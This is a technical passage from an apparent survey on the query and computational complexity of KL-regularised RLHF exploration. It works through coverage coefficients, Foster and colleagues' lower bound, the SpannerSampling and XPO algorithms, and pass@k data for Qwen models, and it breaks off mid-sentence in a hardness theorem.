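The diversity assumption can hide a large factor, 1/C_min. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, this factor is at least d, so the first bound grows at least as fast as d⁵. If the exploration policy in the running example were π_ref, C_min would be at most 0.0001, because only one response in 10,000 has the feature that marks y*. Lee and colleagues suggest getting diverse responses by querying several models or varying the sampling temperature, but neither guarantees that a rare good response will appear. The slope factor 1/κ also remains, and for a logistic curve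 it is exponential in the largest value of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂.

A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound is of order √(rT/β)/(κ·C_min²), up to logarithmic factors, where 2r is the largest rank that Θ can have. The bound contains no explicit power of d, but 1/C_min² is at least d².

### Three exponentials that are easy to confuse

The query counts for comparisons can contain exp(R_max), exp(2/β) and exp(R_max/β), and these have different causes. The values below are for R_max = 1.

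| Factor | Cause | What it multiplies | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exp(R_max) | The logistic curve is flat for lopsided pairs | Labels | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| exp(2/β) | A greedy learner's past policies may rarely give the responses that matter now | Upper bound on a greedy learner's regret | 55 | 490 million |
| exp(R_max/β) | Ceiling on the coverage coefficient | Draws from the model; also feedback, if the learner explores passively | 7.4 | 22,000 |

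Some of the differences are hard to see in the notation. Wang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so exp(R_max) is at most about 2.7 and is absorbed into their constants. For a general reward range, their exp(2/β) would be exp(2R_max/β). This factor appears in their greedy bounds for both scores and comparisons, so it does not come from using comparisons. At β = 1, exp(R_max) and exp(R_max/β) are equal.

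Comparing responses of similar quality deals with exp(R_max), and an exploration bonus removes exp(2/β) from the regret bound. Neither reduces exp(R_max/β), which comes from the number of draws needed to find a response that π_ref rarely gives.

The quantities exp(R_max) and exp(R_max/β) can change independently. In the Bradley–Terry model, a more consistent judge means larger reward differences. If every difference doubles and β doubles too, π* and exp(R_max/β) stay the same, but exp(R_max) is squared.

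## Why running time can grow exponentially as the coefficient shrinks

An exploration bonus reduces the number of judgements needed, but a learner still has to generate a good response before it can learn to prefer it. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of draws this takes is exponential in 1/β, even if the learner can sample from any policy in the linear softmax class.

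### Counting draws instead of seconds

In their framework, the learner starts with a list of the possible prompts and responses and the set of parameter vectors θ it may use. It does not know the reference policy's probabilities or the features of any response. Sampling queries reveal these, under one of two kinds of access:

- **Weak access:** the learner picks a prompt and receives one response from π_ref, along with that response's feature vector.
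- **Strong access:** the learner also picks θ, and the response comes from π_θ. Setting θ = 0 gives π_ref, so strong access includes weak access.

The learner may request a score for any response on the list, including one it has never sampled.

Every sampling query takes at least one step of computation, so a learner that needs a million queries runs for at least a million steps. This kind of lower bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which computations are hard, but it can be far below the true running time because it ignores the work of fitting θ and counts each draw from π_θ as one step even if the draw is slow. Foster and colleagues therefore prove their lower bound for strong access, where the learner can do the most, and design their algorithm to need only weak access.

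### The lower bound

The theorem covers all problems with at most Y responses and a coverage coefficient of at most C*. Features and parameter vectors have d entries and length at most 1, and the reward range is 1. Suppose an algorithm with strong access reaches suboptimality 1/4 with probability at least 3/4 on every such problem. Then either it uses at least Y/8 reward queries, or its number of sampling queries is at least of order

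min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}.

The bound also applies to any stricter target, since that can only be harder to reach.

Using Y/8 reward queries means requesting rewards for an eighth of all possible responses, specifying each one individually. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, so this option is impractical for training a language model.

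### The hidden response

The proof uses a single prompt and a response y* that is hard to find. The reference policy gives y* with probability p, one common response with probability 1 − p, and all other responses, which serve as decoys, with probability zero. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else. The feature vector of y* is θ*, which points in a random direction in d dimensions, and every other feature vector is zero. The proof sets p to the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)).

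At β = 0.05 and C* = 10,000, this gives p = 0.0001. The problem is then the running example, except that there are many decoys and the learner doesn't know the direction of y*'s feature.

The learner must find y* to succeed. The best penalised policy scores at least 1 − β·log(1/p), which is at least 1/2 because p is at least exp(−1/(2β)). A learner that has never seen y* can only guess which response it is, and with eight or more candidates it misses the target at least half the time.

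Until the learner samples y*, every sample has a zero feature vector and every score is 0, so its observations don't help it search. The proof compares the real algorithm with a copy that receives zeros for every query. The two behave identically until the real one finds y*, so up to that point its choices of θ are independent of θ*.

With strong access, the learner could try to guess θ*. Under π_θ, the odds of y* are p·exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β) to 1 − p. The table shows the result for β = 0.05 and p = 0.0001.

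| ⟨θ, θ*⟩ | Probability of y* under π_θ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 0.027% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 1 | 99.998% |

In two dimensions this search is easy. If the learner tries eight evenly spaced directions, one has ⟨θ, θ*⟩ above 0.92, and a sample from that policy is almost certain to be y*. In 8,000 dimensions, a random guess is typically nearly perpendicular to θ*, with |⟨θ, θ*⟩| about 0.01, and the chance that ⟨θ, θ*⟩ reaches 0.46 is below 10⁻³⁶⁰.

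The learner's other option is to keep drawing from π_ref until y* appears, which takes 1/p draws on average. The proof combines the two options as follows:

- If ⟨θ, θ*⟩ is at most β, sampling from π_θ instead of π_ref makes y* at most about e times as likely.
- The chance that a guess does better than that is at most exp(−β²d/2).
- One query therefore finds y* with probability at most of order p + exp(−β²d/2), and the number of queries needed is at least of order one over this sum.

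Since 1/p is the smaller of C* and exp(1/(2β)), this gives the three terms in the theorem.

### How large the bound is

Foster and colleagues simplify the result by assuming d ≥ 1/β³. Under this condition, exp(β²d/2) is at least exp(1/(2β)), so guessing θ* is no easier than sampling, and the bound becomes the smaller of exp(1/(2β)) and C*. The condition requires at least 1,000 dimensions at β = 0.1 and at least 8,000 at β = 0.05.

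A more direct calculation gives a weaker condition. For any fixed θ of length at most 1, the average of exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β) over random directions θ* is at most exp(1/(2β²d)). The chance of finding y* in one query is therefore at most about p·exp(1/(2β²d)), and the number of queries is at least of order

min{exp(1/(2β)), C*} · exp(−1/(2β²d)).

The last factor is at least 0.6 when d ≥ 1/β², which requires only 100 dimensions at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.05. The table compares the two versions when C* is too large to matter.

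| β | d | exp(β²d/2) | exp(1/(2β)) | Published bound | Direct calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.05 | 148 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 148 | 148 | 148 | 141 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 22,026 | 3.5 | 18,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 22,026 | 21,500 |

With ten dimensions at β = 0.1, neither version of the bound is informative, because every algorithm needs at least one query anyway. These figures also omit constant factors. In the direct calculation the factor is about 1/8, so the 141 in the table means only that at least about 18 queries are needed.

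The exponential growth in running time comes from the factor exp(1/(2β)), which is squared each time β is halved. C* limits this growth. The growth can continue in the hard problems because y* becomes rarer as β shrinks, with p = exp(−1/(2β)). For a fixed reference policy, the growth stops, as in the running example.

The exponent is half the one in the ceiling on coverage, exp(R_max/β), because the target of 1/4 is loose. If y* were much rarer than exp(−1/(2β)), the KL penalty for answering with it would cancel most of its reward, and a learner could meet the target without y*. With a target of 0.05 and enough dimensions, the same argument works for p = exp(−0.9/β), and the bound at β = 0.1 rises from about 148 to about 8,100.

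With weak access, the learner can't sample from a guessed π_θ, so each draw finds y* with probability p regardless of the dimension, even when d = 1.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem implies that some problems with coverage up to C* are slow, but many others with the same coverage may be fast. Suppose the hard problem at β = 0.05 also had a middling response, with reference probability 0.01, reward 0.5 and feature vector θ*/2. The coverage coefficient would still be about 9,950. But the learner would find the middling response after about 100 draws, and its feature vector points in the direction of θ*. With strong access, the learner could then sample from the policy for that direction, which gives y* 99.5% of the time. A response with intermediate reward can therefore greatly shorten the search, at least when its feature vector points towards the best response.

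The result also depends on what a query returns. Earlier work on linear bandits often assumes that the learner can compute the response with the largest ⟨θ, φ⟩ for any θ. In the hard problem, two such computations would be enough to find y*. The learner picks any θ and computes the best response for θ and for −θ. One of these two vectors has a positive inner product with θ*, and its best response is y*. Sampling is the easier operation for a language model, but Foster and colleagues note that it is not equivalent to this kind of optimisation in general.

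Anyone running a language model can usually read off the probability of a response it generated, but a query in the main framework returns features, not log-probabilities. Foster and colleagues also discuss a version where queries return log-probabilities instead, which they consider more natural for nonlinear models. They warn that lower bounds may be harder to prove for this version because log-probabilities can carry more information.

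For their own hard problem, the extra information is decisive under strong access. When the learner samples from π_θ and gets the common response, its log-probability is

log(1 − p) − log(1 − p + p·exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β)).

One query at θ = 0 gives p. One query along each of the d coordinate axes then gives one entry of θ*. When β is small, a sample from π_θ* is almost certain to be y*. At β = 0.02 and d = 125,000, this takes about 125,000 queries, while the theorem's bound without log-probabilities is of order 7 × 10¹⁰ for large enough C*. The learner would need very precise values because p is only about 10⁻¹¹.

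This shortcut works against one construction, so it doesn't show that coverage is unnecessary whenever log-probabilities are available. It also fails under weak access, where the log-probability of the common response gives p but no information about θ*. A learner that can only sample from the reference policy still needs about 1/p samples.

### How often real models produce correct answers

Whether this cost matters in practice depends on how rare good responses are. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, drew 1,024 responses per problem from two models before further training. These are their results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

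| Benchmark | Task | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 73.0% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 15.7% | 51.4% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 12.0% | 33.2% | 76.7% |
| CodeContests | Competitive programming | 19.7% | 42.7% | 63.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 36.7% | 91.1% | 100% |
| BoxNet | Planning puzzles | 3.8% | 17.9% | 34.0% |

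On the two AIME sets, a thousand attempts are enough to solve most of the problems that the model usually gets wrong. But its success rate varies widely between problems. On AIME 2025 the average is 12%, and sixteen attempts solve 33% of the problems. If the rate were 12% on every problem, they would solve 87%. On BoxNet, the model failed to solve two thirds of the problems even once. When 1,024 attempts at a problem all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

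Other tasks are even harder for smaller models. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B on ten algorithmic tasks, with sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts per task. The model's pass@16 was 90.6% for converting numbers between bases, but it produced no correct responses on three of the tasks, including cryptarithms and water-jug puzzles.

Some of the high scores come from guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k with a large k is misleading when there are few possible answers, and proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also treats pass@k as a proxy for what a model can do. The clearest case is GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time, which is higher than the model's 91.1%. AIME answers are whole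 numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 uniform guesses would solve 64% of problems. But guessing explains little of the AIME scores at smaller budgets. With 64 attempts, uniform guessing would solve about 6% of problems, while the model solved 46% of AIME 2025.

Checks of the reasoning also suggest that many rare successes are genuine. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the base model's correct answers to GSM8K school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The same was true of five of six hard AIME 2024 problems, after they excluded one ambiguous case. Random programs almost never pass a full set of tests, so the CodeContests figures are probably more reliable than those for multiple-choice questions.

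### From success rates to coverage

When rewards are 0 or 1, a prompt's coverage coefficient depends only on β and the model's success rate p, by the same formula as in the running example. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient is 7.3 at β = 0.5, 129 at β = 0.2 and 957 at β = 0.1. At the very small values of β common in reasoning training, it is 1/p.

The coefficient C is harder to measure for a whole benchmark because it depends on the worst prompt, while pass@k is an average. Seven of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had no correct answer in 1,024 attempts, so the data put no upper limit on C. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use a milder measure, which averages 1/p across prompts, where p is the probability of an optimal response. If the success rate on each of those seven problems is below 0.3%, they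 alone contribute at least 78 to this average, and a single impossible problem would make it infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) replaces the worst-case number with a coverage profile and proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work.

Cheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which can make some rare responses impossible. The theory uses the model's unmodified probabilities, under which those responses may still appear.

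A low success rate can also increase the amount of feedback needed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a common type of training method without a KL penalty, on a simplified language model that produces one token at a time. For prompts where the base model is correct with probability at least α, they prove that a version of the method reaches error ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, where γ is the margin by which the correct token beats the others. This is nearly the best possible in their setting, which assumes a margin instead of a fixed feature dimension. They also point out that the coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues doesn't depend on the target accuracy.

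Some methods can be slow even when the base model has good coverage. Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet plain gradient ascent on expected reward needs exponentially many steps in 1/√ε to reduce the shortfall in unpenalised reward to ε. Early in training, the average reward rises while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the base model.

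In practice, training can raise or lower coverage. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but its pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83.3%. On BoxNet, where the model had rarely succeeded, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. Anyone who uses the trained model as the reference policy for another round therefore has to measure its coverage again.

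## An algorithm whose running time follows coverage

Foster and colleagues' lower bound shows that, on some problems, the number of draws must grow with the coverage coefficient C. For their algorithm, SpannerSampling, the number of draws is C times a polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and R_max, while the number of scores it requests does not depend on C. It needs only weak access, so π_ref is the one model it draws responses from directly.

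SpannerSampling has two phases. The first builds a small set of scored pairs that covers the feature directions π_ref produces reasonably often. The second learns a policy, using this set to determine where its reward estimate is reliable.

### Drawing many pairs and scoring few

The algorithm works with the feature difference of a pair of responses, v = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), because only differences in reward are certain to be linear. It keeps a d × d matrix Σ, which starts as a constant λ times the identity matrix and gains vvᵀ for every pair it has scored. The uncertainty of a new pair is

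u = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

This is small when earlier pairs already cover the direction of v. The first phase repeats the following steps for T_prompt prompts:

1. Take a new prompt.
2. Draw a pair of responses from π_ref and compute u.
3. If u is above a threshold ν, request a score for both responses, add vvᵀ to Σ and go to the next prompt.
4. Otherwise draw another pair, up to a limit of T_span pairs for this prompt.

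The threshold is ν = β/(R_max√d), up to constants and logarithms. With high probability, a least-squares fit to the scored pairs estimates the reward difference of any pair to within about u·R_max√d, so the error is at most β when u is at most ν. The two-batch method must also reach this accuracy before the fast rate applies.

In the running example with β = 0.1 and noisy scores, d = 1, λ = 1 and ν is about 0.1. A pair without y* has v = 0 and u = 0, so the algorithm discards it unscored. The first pair that contains y* has u = 1. After k such pairs, u is 1/√(1 + k), which falls to 0.1 when k = 99, so the algorithm requests 198 scores, two for each pair. Only one pair in 5,000 contains y*, so collecting 99 of them takes about a million draws. The first batch of the two-batch method also needs about a million draws here, but that method requests a score for every draw.

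The same thing happens in d dimensions. Each scored pair multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u², which is more than 1 + ν². But feature vectors have length at most 1, so after k pairs the determinant is at most (λ + 4k/d)^d. A quantity that must grow exponentially in k and can grow only like k^d soon reaches its limit. Working this out gives k of order d/ν², or

R_max²d²/β²

up to logarithms. Neither T_span nor C appears in this limit, so the algorithm can draw as many pairs as it likes without needing more scores.

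The algorithm needs the extra draws to find directions that π_ref rarely produces. If, for some prompt, a pair drawn from π_ref is uncertain with probability above about 1/T_span, then T_span draws will almost certainly include an uncertain pair, and the algorithm will score it. This can happen only about d/ν² times, so if T_prompt is much larger than that, it happens for very few prompts. For all other prompts, the probability of drawing an uncertain pair from π_ref is below about 1/T_span. A response is at most C times as likely under π* as under π_ref, so replacing one response in the pair with a draw from π* raises this probability to at most about C/T_span. To make it negligible, T_span must grow in proportion to C.

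### Learning with a truncated reward

The second phase runs for T_exp rounds:

1. Fit θ̂ by least squares to the score differences of all pairs scored so far, in both phases.
2. Take a new prompt, draw a response y′ from π_ref and request its score.
3. For any other response y, estimate its advantage over y′ as r̂(y) = ⟨θ̂, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩ if the pair's uncertainty is at most ν, and as zero otherwise.
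4. Draw y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(y)/β) and request its score.

Each round defines a policy, and the algorithm returns one of the T_exp policies at random.

Setting r̂ to zero assumes that an uncertain response is exactly as good as y′. An optimistic algorithm such as KL-UCB would instead add a bonus to the response's estimated reward. SpannerSampling doesn't need the bonus because uncertain pairs are rare under π* by the end of the first phase, so ignoring them loses little.

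In the trusted directions every error is at most β, so the squared-error bound applies. The loss in a round is at most 1/β times the mean squared error under the current policy, plus a small amount for the ignored directions. The algorithm draws y from that policy, so large errors soon lead to informative scores. Over all the rounds the squared errors add up to at most order R_max²d², so the average loss is at most of order R_max²d²/(βT_exp).

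### Why truncation keeps rejection sampling affordable

Step 4 uses rejection sampling, with r̂ in place of the true reward. The sampler first estimates the normalising constant by averaging exp(r̂/β) over draws from π_ref. The number of draws the sampler needs is proportional to the largest ratio of the target policy to π_ref.

Without truncation, this ratio could be very large even on an easy problem. Suppose all responses are equally good, so that π* = π_ref and C = 1. Suppose also that one response has a reference probability of one in a million and features in a direction that no scored pair covers. The scores do not determine the estimate in that direction, and least squares might give this response an advantage of 1. At β = 0.1, the estimated policy would then produce it about 21,500 times as often as π_ref does. Because of this estimation error, each sample would require tens of thousands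 of draws.

With truncation, Foster and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 2e²C, or about 15C, for most prompts and most choices of y′. The argument has three parts:

- In a trusted direction, r̂ is within β of the true reward difference, so exp(r̂/β) is wrong by a factor of at most e. An error of this size can affect both a response's weight and the normalising constant, which gives e².
- If π* gives uncertain responses at most half the time, the trusted responses alone supply at least half of the true normalising constant. This gives the factor of 2.
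- An uncertain response has the same weight as y′, and the ratio for y′ under π* is at most C.

The sampler needs C, or an upper bound on it, to set the acceptance probabilities and the number of draws per prompt in the first phase. C is hard to bound from samples, and the upper bound exp(R_max/β), which always holds, can be far larger than C.

### The guarantee

Foster and colleagues' introduction describes the query counts only as polynomial. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the powers. Up to constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling reaches an average suboptimality of ε with

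- R_max²d²/(β·min{ε, β}) reward queries,
- C·(R_max²/β²)·(reward queries)² sampling queries, and
- R_max⁴d²/(β³ε) prompts.

Substituting the first count into the second gives sampling queries of order

C·R_max⁶d⁴/(β⁴·min{ε, β}²).

For d = 10, β = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, this is about 100,000 reward queries and 10¹² × C sampling queries. XPO's count of d²/ε² would be a million reward queries. SpannerSampling also needs 10 million prompts, 100 times the number of reward queries, so most prompts never lead to a reward query. This ratio is R_max²/β² whenever ε is below β, although Foster and colleagues call the number of prompts slightly larger than the number of reward queries.

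The table keeps d = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, and takes C from the running example at each β.

| β | C | Reward queries | Sampling queries divided by C | Sampling queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 20,000 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.2 | 146 | 50,000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 100,000 | 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

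Halving β doubles the number of reward queries. It multiplies the number of sampling queries by 16 and also by the factor by which C grows, which is 47 when β falls from 0.2 to 0.1 but only 1.4 when β falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

The minimum in the formulas comes from the algorithm's two phases. The first uses about R_max²d²/β² reward queries regardless of the target accuracy ε, because its own accuracy is always set to β. The second uses about R_max²d²/(βε). When ε is above β, the first phase uses more queries than the second, and the total stops falling as the target loosens. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, SpannerSampling needs about 10,000 reward queries, while XPO's formula gives 2,500.

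When the feedback consists of comparisons instead of scores, the bound on reward queries is larger by the usual factor of exp(R_max). SpannerSampling does not pair responses by similar quality, since at least one response in every pair comes from π_ref.

### Which powers are necessary

The sampling count in the theorem looks larger than the proof requires. For any choice of the three round numbers, Foster and colleagues bound the average suboptimality by

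(R_max²/β)·[d²/T_exp + R_max²d²/(β²T_prompt) + C/T_span],

up to constants and logarithms. Making each term about ε gives the following numbers for the same example:

| Quantity | Order | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds in the second phase (T_exp) | R_max²d²/(βε) | 100,000 |
| Prompts in the first phase (T_prompt) | R_max⁴d²/(β³ε) | 10 million |
| Pairs per prompt (T_span) | C·R_max²/(βε) | 1,000 × C |

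The first phase then takes about 10¹⁰ × C draws, and the second about 100,000 × C. The total is of order C·R_max⁶d²/(β⁴ε²). It grows as d² instead of d⁴ and is a hundredth of the theorem's figure at d = 10.

Almost all of this work consists of checks that find no pair to score. The first phase can score only about 10,000 pairs, so on at least 99.9% of the 10 million prompts it draws its full allowance of pairs without requesting a score. The bound includes this many checks because it has to cover problems where an important direction appears on only a few prompts. In the running example, which has a single prompt, the first phase needed about a million draws, or about 140 × C.

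When d is large enough and C is at most exp(1/(2β)), the upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to C, so some dependence on coverage is unavoidable and the algorithm has the right power of C. But the lower bound is for a fixed target, and it has no powers of d, 1/β or 1/ε to match the remaining factor of 10¹⁰ or 10¹². Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the powers in the upper bound.

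The number of reward queries is closer to optimal. Its 1/(βε) rate is the best possible for small ε, but the number grows as d², while the lower bound implied by Ji and colleagues' result is linear in d.

### Sampling from the finished policy

SpannerSampling outputs a procedure for choosing among draws from π_ref. To answer a prompt, the procedure draws a response y′ from π_ref, computes the truncated reward estimates relative to y′ and runs the rejection sampler again. This requires no reward queries, but every answer takes on the order of C draws.

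The constants in this running time are large. The algorithm sets its rejection threshold M to 8e²C, or about 59C, and allows the sampler to fail with probability 1/T_exp. With T_exp = 100,000, estimating the normalising constant takes 4M·log(400,000) draws, or about 3,000C. Finding an acceptable response takes another 59C or so on average. At C = 6,900, the total is about 21 million draws for one answer. Someone who knew the true reward and the best acceptance probabilities would need at most 6,900 on average. The constants come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version could probably use far smaller ones, but the number of draws per answer would still grow in proportion to C.

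A developer could try to avoid this computation by training an ordinary model to imitate the procedure's answers. The theorem would not apply to the new model, which would have errors of its own.

### Later work on the cost

No paper since March 2025 appears to improve the powers of d, 1/β and 1/ε for the same problem. Huang and colleagues have the nearest result, but for a different goal. They study linear softmax policies without a fixed penalty in the objective and measure success by plain reward. Their algorithm, PPO-NoClip, simplifies the standard training method PPO. In each stage, it makes the current policy the new reference, draws and scores a batch of responses, and takes gradient steps on the penalised reward with a large β.

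A large β keeps each stage's target close to its reference, so the algorithm never needs to use rejection sampling to imitate a distant policy. If each stage found its optimum exactly, T stages with coefficient β would still end at the same policy as a single stage with coefficient β/T. Huang and colleagues prove that about C·B³d/ε³ samples are enough. Here B is the largest feature length times the length of θ*, and C is now their milder coverage measure from the previous section, which averages 1/p across prompts.

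Suppose a single prompt's best response has reference probability 0.0001, with d = 10, B = R_max = 1 and an allowed shortfall of 0.02 in plain reward. PPO-NoClip needs about 10¹⁰ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and requests a score for every one. SpannerSampling can guarantee the same shortfall with ε = 0.01 and β ≈ 0.0011. It then needs about 85 million reward queries, roughly 150 times fewer, but the theorem's sampling count is 6 × 10²⁵, and even the smaller count from the proof is 7 × 10²¹. Compared with PPO-NoClip, SpannerSampling therefore has a better bound on feedback but a far worse bound on computation for this goal.

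*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) also works in stages, running SpannerSampling on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The optimal policy for each task becomes the reference for the next, so each run depends only on the coverage between neighbouring tasks. If four steps each have a coefficient of 10, the total computation is proportional to 40, whereas the coefficient for going directly to the last task could be as high as 10,000. This reduction requires a model that can sample each intermediate policy directly. If the learner has to produce each one by rejection sampling from the one before, the computation multiplies across steps and the advantage disappears.

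The method is difficult to extend beyond linear features because its limit on reward queries relies on there being only d directions to cover. Foster and colleagues expect that extending it to reward classes with a bounded eluder dimension would be fairly straightforward, but they are less sure how to treat transformers.

Several practical methods keep the linear test and take the features from a language model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) takes them from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the last-layer hidden states of a frozen model and adds a bonus proportional to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the quantity that SpannerSampling compares with its threshold. The theorem assumes that reward differences are linear in the features, which may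 not hold for hidden states.

Asghari and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and choose which pairs to send for comparison using a neural network that estimates the uncertainty in its reward predictions. With Gemma models, their method matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. The method also learns online and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing informative pairs.

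## Why changing only the training loss does not give a fast algorithm

SpannerSampling samples on the order of C responses for every answer it gives, even after training. Putting the exploration into the training loss avoids this, because the learner trains an ordinary policy and samples from it directly. XPO, the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, works this way and needs few reward queries. But Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that no method of this type, including XPO, can always run in reasonable time on linear softmax policies.

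### How XPO adds exploration to the loss

In each round, XPO draws one response from its current policy and one from π_ref, requests a comparison and retrains. The starting point for its loss is the DPO loss. If y₊ is the preferred response in a pair and y₋ is the other one, each pair contributes

−log σ(β·log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − β·log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))),

where σ is the logistic function. By the closed form for the optimal policy, the quantity inside σ is the reward difference that the policy π implies. Minimising the loss therefore fits these implied differences to the judge's choices. For a linear softmax policy the difference is ⟨θ, φ(y₊) − φ(y₋)⟩, so this is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex and easy to solve.

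XPO adds one term to the sum of these losses:

α·Σ log π(ỹ_i).

Here ỹ_i is the response from π_ref in round i, and α is a small positive weight. Because the learner minimises the loss, this term moves probability from the reference responses to other responses.

To see why this is a form of optimism, write out the term for a linear softmax policy:

log π_θ(ỹ) = log π_ref(ỹ) − (β·log Z_θ − ⟨θ, φ(ỹ)⟩)/β.

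If θ were the true parameter, β·log Z_θ would be the highest achievable penalised score, and ⟨θ, φ(ỹ)⟩ would be the reward of the reference response. The new term therefore favours values of θ that imply a large possible improvement over π_ref. The DPO loss limits this optimism to values of θ that fit the comparisons.

In the running example at β = 0.1, the DPO loss is the same for all θ until a comparison includes y*, so the added term alone determines the next policy. If θ can take any value from −1 to 1, that term is smallest at θ = 1, so XPO tries y* as readily as KL-UCB does.

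### Why XPO needs few queries

The analysis in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* splits the suboptimality of a policy into two parts. Write r̂ for the reward that the policy π_θ implies. For a single prompt,

suboptimality = β·E_ref[log π_θ − log π*] + (E_π_θ[r̂ − r] − E_ref[r̂ − r]),

where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. The first part is what the added term makes small. The second is the error in predicting the reward difference between a response from π_θ and one from π_ref. XPO requests feedback on exactly such pairs, so a large error soon leads to informative comparisons.

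The resulting query count depends on coverability, not on how well π_ref covers good responses. Coverability is the smallest coverage coefficient that a single sampling distribution could have for every policy in the class. In the running example, a distribution that returns y* half the time and otherwise samples from π_ref has a coverage coefficient of about 2, however rare y* is under π_ref.

For linear softmax policies, a more general version of the theorem gives the number of queries that Foster and colleagues cite, which is of order d²/ε². That number assumes the feedback consists of scores. The theorem for comparisons has a factor of exp(2R_max) in the suboptimality, so the number of queries has a factor of exp(4R_max), which is about 55 at R_max = 1.

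### Why the new loss is hard to minimise

The function log Z_θ is convex in θ, and XPO's loss contains it with a minus sign. The loss is therefore a convex function plus a concave one, which can have several separate minima.

Suppose π_ref gives two rare responses with probability 0.0001 each, one with φ = 1 and the other with φ = −1, and all other responses have φ = 0. A positive θ makes the first rare response good and the second bad, and a negative θ does the reverse. At β = 0.1, log Z_θ is 0 at θ = 0 and 1.16 at both θ = 1 and θ = −1. Until a comparison includes a rare response, XPO's loss is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at the ends of the range, θ = 1 and θ = −1.

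When θ is a single parameter, the learner can try both ends of its range, but with d parameters the range can be a box with 2^d corners. A good corner may differ from a bad one in many entries.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* notes that the loss is non-convex and predicts that minimising it becomes harder as β shrinks. It also states, without proof, that the loss becomes convex once β is above about R_max. This must assume that the comparisons are informative, because the loss in the two-response example is concave at every β, although it is almost flat when β is large. Exploration matters little when β is at least R_max anyway, because C is then at most e.

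A non-convex loss is not necessarily hard to minimise, and people routinely train neural networks on such losses. The paper left open whether some method could minimise XPO's loss quickly, or whether a different exploration term would avoid the problem.

### Proper exploration

Foster and colleagues answer both questions with one definition. An algorithm explores properly if it draws each response it sends for feedback from some policy π_θ in the class it trains. The algorithm can choose θ using everything it has seen so far, and its final policy can be any policy, including one outside the class.

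Any method that changes only the loss is proper, because the loss determines which θ the learner uses in the next round, but the response still comes from π_θ. This includes Online DPO, XPO and any future method that adds a new exploration term to the loss but keeps the same class of policies.

SpannerSampling is improper in both phases. In the first phase, it draws responses from π_ref, which belongs to the policy class, but uses their features to decide which ones to send for scoring. The scored responses therefore have a different distribution from π_ref. In the second phase, it samples from a truncated policy, which is generally not a linear softmax policy.

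### The hardness theorem

The theorem depends on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing up to three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false", at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The hypothesis is that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can do this in time 2^o(n) for n clauses, meaning that the exponent must grow in proportion to n. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time such as 2^√n.

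Under this hypothesis, Foster and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm for linear softmax policies can have both

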